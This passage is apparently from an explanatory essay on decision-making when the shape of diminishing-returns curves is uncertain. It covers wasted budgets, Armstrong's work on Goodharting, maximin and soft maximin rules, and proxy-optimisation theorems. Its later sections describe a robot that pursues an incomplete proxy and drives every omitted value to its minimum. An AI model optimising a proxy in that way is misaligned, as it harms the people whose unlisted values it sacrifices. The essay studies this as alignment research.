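A mild error about the curve wastes more when the coefficients are very unequal. If they are 0.9 for friendship and 0.1 for leisure, assuming square roots when the true curve is logarithmic gives leisure 1.2 units instead of 10 and wastes 12 per cent. The same error wastes nothing when the coefficients are equal, because every bent curve in the table then gives an even split.

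Choosing the wrong curve also does more harm when the person is deciding how much to spend in total. In the parkland example, where each hectare cost 3 per cent of the value of the first eight, the best amount was 10 hectares with the exponential curve and 76 with the power curve. A small change in curvature can reverse a close ranking, as it could for the Italian health services, but this usually does little harm because the two options are worth nearly the same.

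### Misjudging many goods at once

For logarithmic curves there is an exact formula for the loss. Suppose an agent shops for a household that values its purchases at

c₁ ln x₁ + c₂ ln x₂ + … + cₙ ln xₙ

The best plan spends a share fⱼ = cⱼ/C of the budget on each good, where C is the sum of the coefficients. If the agent spends the shares gⱼ instead, the household loses

C × [f₁ ln(f₁/g₁) + f₂ ln(f₂/g₂) + … + fₙ ln(fₙ/gₙ)]

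The part in brackets is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of proportions is from another. For shares of 60 and 40 per cent and a split of 69 to 31, it is 0.019, the same as before.

Neglecting a good is worse than overdoing it. If a good deserves 10 units out of 100, giving it 1 wastes about 13 per cent of the budget, while giving it 19 wastes about 3 per cent. As the neglected good's share approaches zero, the loss grows without limit.

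In a simulation of this household, researchers gave the agent random errors in the coefficients and had it rank 1,000 possible budgets from worst to best. When the errors were typically a factor of about 3, budgets that the agent ranked higher were better on average, right up to its top choice. When the errors were typically a factor of about 20, quality rose until about the 950th place and then dropped sharply. The agent would have done better to pick a budget at the 95th percentile than its favourite, probably because the favourite spent too little on some good whose value the agent had badly underestimated. The effect was strongest with few goods of similar value. An agent that knew how large its errors tended to be could correct its estimates before acting, and the researchers expect this would remove the problem.

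When only the coefficients are uncertain, the agent can calculate average total value from the expected coefficients, because total value is linear in each cⱼ. This shortcut does not work when the shape of the curve is uncertain.

### Two rewards at nearly even odds

Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, uses a robot to show how much a decision depends on the shape of the curve. The robot can move along a row of three squares. Only one of the two end squares earns it a point per turn, and it can't find out which. It gives the left square a probability of 50.1 per cent, so a turn there is worth 0.501 points on average, compared with 0.499 on the right. The robot therefore goes left and stays there forever.

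This looks like a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Armstrong argues that the robot is right if the rewards really are linear. Even someone who cares only about the right square would approve of a robot that serves the likelier reward, if they had not yet learned the probabilities and knew that each square was equally likely to turn out to be the more probable one. A robot that went back and forth would waste turns on the middle square.

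The result changes if the rewards diminish even slightly. Suppose that after n turns on a square, the next turn there is worth

1 / (ln n + 1)

The curvature η of this reward is also 1/(ln n + 1), or about 0.30 after ten turns and 0.07 after a million, so over long periods the total grows almost in a straight line. Yet the best plan now keeps returning to both squares, as long as neither probability is zero, because the next turn on either square eventually becomes worth less than a turn on the other.

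The robot could take a long time to switch squares, however. If crossing took no time and the left square had a probability of 90 per cent, the robot would first leave it after about 3,000 turns. At 99 per cent it would stay for more than 10⁴² turns. If the nth turn on a square were worth 1/n instead, as it roughly is on a logarithmic curve, the robot would leave after about 9 turns at 90 per cent and 99 turns at 99 per cent. A robot with slightly diminishing rewards serves both possibilities in principle, but if returns diminish too slowly, it won't switch within anyone's lifetime.

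A linear robot may also compromise if a good compromise is available. If some square earned 0.7 points under the likelier reward and 0.5 under the other, it would average 0.60 points, and the robot would choose it over either extreme.

Armstrong concludes that people needn't unduly fear Goodhart effects if four conditions hold:

- The machine averages over the candidate rewards instead of following the most likely one.
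- The right candidate is on the list, and its probability isn't unduly low, for example because it is complicated.
- All the candidates are on comparable scales.
- If the right reward has diminishing returns, the learning process includes them explicitly.

He thinks it will be hardest to make sure that the right candidate gets a fair probability.

A learning process could also overestimate how quickly value diminishes. In *The reverse Goodhart problem*, Armstrong points out that this is the milder mistake. If total well-being is what matters and a government instead does its best for the worst-off, total well-being may rise by less than it could have, but it needn't collapse. The first column of the table of wasted budgets is consistent with this, since acting on a logarithm when value is actually linear wastes 13 per cent of the budget. A reader correctly objected that replacing total value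 with its logarithm wouldn't change any action, at least without uncertainty. The milder error therefore arises only when someone applies too much diminishing to each component or person separately before adding them up.

### The straightest curve dominates the average

In a comment on *When Goodharting is optimal*, a reader objected that the exact shape of the diminishing-returns curve may be hard to infer, and that using the wrong rate could lead to slightly milder Goodhart problems. Averaging over every candidate curve might not help either, the reader argued, because the slowly diminishing ones would probably dominate. Armstrong replied in one line that those candidates should be renormalised so that they don't dominate.

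Suppose a planner gives even odds to the two parkland curves, the power curve and the saturating exponential, and averages them. Both curves equal 1 at 8 hectares per thousand residents.

| Parkland | Marginal value per hectare, power curve | Marginal value per hectare, exponential | Power curve's share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 ha | 0.075 | 0.049 | 61% |
| 16 ha | 0.056 | 0.009 | 86% |
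| 40 ha | 0.039 | 0.00006 | 99.8% |
| 80 ha | 0.029 | 0.00000001 | almost 100% |

At 80 hectares, the power curve's marginal value is about two million times the exponential's, so the average of the two is about half the power curve's marginal value. A curve can dominate the average in this way even if its probability is small. For example, the person's answers are consistent with a curve that rises in a straight line beyond 8 hectares, at 0.091 per hectare. If the planner gives that curve a probability of 1 per cent, the expected value of another hectare never falls below 0.0009. If a hectare costs less than that, a planner who relies on the average will always have reason to add another.

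The planner could renormalise both curves to equal 1 at 80 hectares instead of at 8, which divides the power curve by 3.9 and the exponential by 1.2. The power curve still accounts for nearly all the marginal value at 80 hectares, but that value falls to about a quarter of what it was, so the planner has less reason to spend money on more hectares rather than on something else.

Another reader in the same discussion observed that changing the scale has the same effect on decisions as changing the probabilities. If a hectare still costs 3 per cent of the value of the first eight on each curve, setting both curves to 1 at 80 hectares is equivalent to lowering the power curve's probability from 50 to 24 per cent. The best amount of parkland then falls by a third, from about 18 hectares to about 12, which is more than the small distortions Armstrong says every standard way of renormalising introduces.

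So the choice of scale needs a reason, and there usually is one when the curves describe a single person. The person judged amounts up to 8 hectares and can say what those are worth in money or library hours, which gives both curves a common unit at 8 hectares. Nobody has asked what the range up to 80 hectares is worth, so setting the curves equal there is an assumption. If the planner distrusts the power curve at large amounts, it is clearer to give that curve a lower probability and say why. Renormalising is easier to defend when the candidates have no shared unit, as when they come from rival moral theories.

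### Preparing for the worst curve

The rule used so far is to choose the action a with the highest expected value:

maximise p₁V₁(a) + p₂V₂(a) + …

Here V₁ and V₂ are the candidate value functions and p₁ and p₂ their probabilities. A planner who can't justify any probabilities may prefer a worst-case rule, also called maximin:

maximise the smallest of V₁(a), V₂(a), …

Wang (2024), in *Preference Robust Ordinal Priority Approach with Preference Elicitation under Incomplete Information*, applies this idea to a set of curves. The set contains every curve that rises, is concave, runs from 0 to 1, stays within a limit on its steepness and fits the person's answers. The method finds the worst curve in the set and uses it to rank the options.

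For parkland, the lowest rising concave curve through the three answers is one straight line from 0 to 2.5 hectares, another from 2.5 to 8, and flat afterwards. At a cost of 0.03 per hectare, the best amount is exactly 8 hectares. The worst-case rule therefore leads to the proposal to trust a curve only within its tested range.

The worst-case rule can be much less cautious than it sounds. If we know only that the curves for friendship and leisure are concave and rise from 0 at no units to 1 at 100, the lowest possible curve is a straight line. Giving all 100 units to friendship then guarantees a value of 0.60, while a split of 60 to 40 guarantees only 0.52, so the rule gives leisure nothing. This is the same choice that wasted the most when the true curve was bent. A single answer from the person avoids most of that waste. If they put the midvalue point of each good at 25 units, the rule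 gives leisure 25 units, which would waste only 0.4 per cent of the budget if the true curve is a square root.

Armstrong himself objects that minimums ignore how likely each possibility is and how much we would have to give up to guard against it. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 features of a society is indispensable, but nobody knows which. Losing one feature then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ruining everything, so an average treats it as a loss of about 0.1 per cent. A minimum treats every feature as indispensable. If one is already missing, a planner who follows the minimum would give up nearly everything else for a tiny chance of restoring it.

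He adds that anyone with a good reason to use a minimum can include that reason in the average. Someone who fears that running out of parkland would be a disaster, for example, can include a candidate curve that falls steeply near zero. He allows that people may overestimate their ability to write down everything they care about, and that a crude minimum might then be safer in practice, but he still expects a carefully built average to do better. The friendship example supports him, because the minimum didn't protect anyone from the error that mattered in that case.

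### Soft maximin

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, look for a compromise between the average and the minimum. They score each action on several objectives, which could be the preferences of different people or moral views that each have some chance of being right. The score x is the gain or loss compared with doing nothing. One of their functions transforms it as follows before adding up the results:

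f(x) = ln(cx + 1) for gains, and f(x) = 1 − e^(−cx) for losses

Gains count for less and less as they grow, while losses count for more and more, so one very bad score can outweigh several good ones. The constant c sets the scale. A simpler version uses 1 − e^(−cx) for both gains and losses, but its value never exceeds 1, so increasing an already large gain adds almost nothing.

The same function can combine the two parkland curves. Suppose the city has 8 hectares and considers expanding to 18. After costs, it gains 0.32 if the power curve is right and loses 0.10 if the exponential curve is. With c = 1, the function converts these values to 0.28 and −0.10, and the city should expand. With c = 10, it converts them to 1.44 and −1.62, and the city shouldn't expand, even though only the unit of value has changed.

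Smith and colleagues found that scale mattered in their experiments too. They trained simulated agents in four small grid worlds, where each agent had to finish a task without causing side effects. In one, the agent delivered bottles that broke if it dropped them. The researchers multiplied the task reward or the side-effect penalty by factors from 0.01 to 100. When the task reward in the bottle world was a hundred times larger, the simpler function's score fell from 4.6 to −16.3, while the score for the function with separate formulas for gains and losses fell only from 5.6 to 5.4. But the score for the function with separate formulas fell to −4.3 when the penalty was a hundred times larger.

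No method performed best in every case. By the end of training, the best new function performed about as well as an older threshold-based rule. The evidence supports treating gains and losses differently, but it doesn't show how to choose c.

The table compares the rules for the parkland decision. The last two columns give net value, on a scale where the first 8 hectares are worth 1 and each hectare costs 0.03.

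| Rule | Amount chosen | If the power curve is right | If the exponential is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, curves equal at 8 ha | 18 ha | 1.08 | 0.66 |
| Expected value, curves equal at 80 ha | 12 ha | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Soft maximin, c = 1 | 16 ha | 1.03 | 0.71 |
| Soft maximin, c = 10 | 13 ha | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Worse of the two curves | 10 ha | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Worst rising concave curve that fits | 8 ha | 0.76 | 0.76 |

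At even odds, the expected-value rule risks little here, because building 18 hectares instead of 8 could lose 0.10 or gain 0.32. A planner with more to lose, or with no idea of the odds, has more reason to be cautious. But no rule gives a result near the 1.54 that 76 hectares would give if the power curve is right.

### Asking another question first

A planner who learned which curve was right would build either 76 or 10 hectares, depending on the curve, for an average net value of 1.16. Without that knowledge, the best choice gives 0.87. A perfectly reliable answer is worth at most the difference, 0.29, which is the cost of almost ten hectares. An answer that identifies the right curve four times in five is worth about 0.10, or the cost of three hectares. Building 16 hectares in one district as a trial, then asking its residents new questions, might therefore be worth the cost.

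However uncertain the curve is, learning more about it is useful only if the answer could change the decision. If the city could never afford more than 8 hectares, it would gain nothing from learning how the curve continues beyond that point. Similarly, a person dividing 100 units between friendship and leisure with equal coefficients doesn't need to know whether both curves are logarithms or square roots, because the best choice is 50 units each in either case.

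Smith and colleagues suggest that a machine should consult a human when its cautious rule rules out an action it would have chosen by a simple sum and it has no other usable plan. This also addresses a weakness of strict maximin that they call decision paralysis. If each action has a 10 per cent chance of doing harm on each of 20 independent objectives, only 12 per cent of actions harm none of them, so doing nothing will usually have the best minimum.

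### When a component is missing

Every rule so far assumes that the list of components is complete. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study what happens when it is incomplete. In their model, a person cares about several components of the world, and more of each is better, but resources are limited. The person gives a robot a proxy, a goal that includes only some of the components.

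If the robot settles on a final state, every component left out of the proxy will be at its lowest possible level. If one were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a component in the proxy, and score higher, so the state wouldn't be final.

That needn't be bad, if the omitted components matter little. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show when it becomes as bad as one likes. The condition is that moving far enough in any direction always leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than any level one cares to name. If it holds, and an omitted component can fall low enough, pursuing the proxy eventually pushes true value below any chosen level. Diminishing returns are what usually make the condition hold. For each component, take

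sensitivity = marginal value / marginal resource cost

It is enough that each sensitivity never rises as its component grows and approaches zero, if values and costs both add up across components and marginal costs never become negligible.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its owner values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and total value is the sum of the four. Raising a component to a given level takes that level squared in resources, and 100 units are available. Each component's value therefore grows with the square root of the resources put into it. The best plan puts 25 units into each component and reaches a total value of 20. If no component can fall below zero, a recommender that knows only about revenue and engagement puts 50 units into each and reaches 14.1. The owner could have reached that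 total with half the resources by dividing them equally among all four components.

The share of the budget that such an omission wastes depends heavily on curvature. Suppose a proxy leaves out half of a set of equally valuable goods, all with curves from the power family. The omission wastes none of the budget when η is 0, 21 per cent when η is 0.25, half when η is 0.5, and all of it when η is 1. Estimating η carefully for the goods on the list won't help with the missing ones.

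Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The robot could keep the omitted components at their present levels, which is hard to do if nobody has listed them. Or the person could revise the proxy at regular intervals. If the robot might waste resources without limit, the plan with the best worst case is to switch it off at once, which is decision paralysis again. But if it reduces omitted components only to improve those in the proxy, the person can put the components with the highest sensitivities in the proxy, let the robot work, and then choose again, and each round makes things better if it is short enough.

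### A weaker condition

Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this theorem explains too little and requires too much. He considers a world with two goods, happiness x and beauty y, whose total value is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. This world meets the theorem's condition. Suppose it starts with 2 of each good, for a total of 4, and someone maximises happiness alone. They end with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, which is slightly better than the start. The theorem predicts a loss when the lower limits are lower, but here beauty can't fall far enough to cause one.

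The condition also rules out any value function with a limit on how bad things can get. Neth replaces x + y with a bounded, S-shaped function of the same sum. The condition then fails, but maximising happiness alone still sacrifices beauty and misses the best state, which has 3.32 of each.

He proposes two simpler conditions. Under Minimal Balance, at least one omitted component is above its minimum in every best possible state, so pursuing the proxy to the end fails to reach any of those states. Under Actual Balance, some omitted component is above its minimum now, and every possible state with that component at its minimum is worse than the present, so pursuing the proxy to the end leaves the world worse than it started. In the example, Actual Balance holds if the world starts with 3 of each good, since the total falls from 6 to 4.25, but not if it starts with 2 of each.

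Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, but it turns the problem into a question people can answer. An analyst can ask, "Would any achievable amount of happiness make up for having no beauty at all?" The answer requires only a ranking of states, so it doesn't depend on η, a unit of value or strength of preference. A person who can't say whether their curve for beauty is a logarithm or a square root may still be sure they would never accept a world without it.

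Neth also measures the loss from using a proxy by comparing the state it leads to with the best possible one. Starting with 2 units of each good, pursuing happiness alone raises total value by 0.25 but leaves it 2.4 below the best possible total of 6.64. Finding out the true value of every component is worthwhile if doing so would reduce total value by less than 2.4. The same calculation applies to asking another question about parkland.

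He doubts that regularly revising the proxy solves the problem, because people would have to measure every component to find the most sensitive ones, and they use proxies when they can't do that. His alternative requires less information. Someone pursues the best proxy they have, stops as soon as things seem to be getting worse, and looks for a better one. They don't need to know the curves, but they do have to notice the decline in time and recognise its cause. For example, a city might build over its last meadow and not realise how valuable it was until years later.
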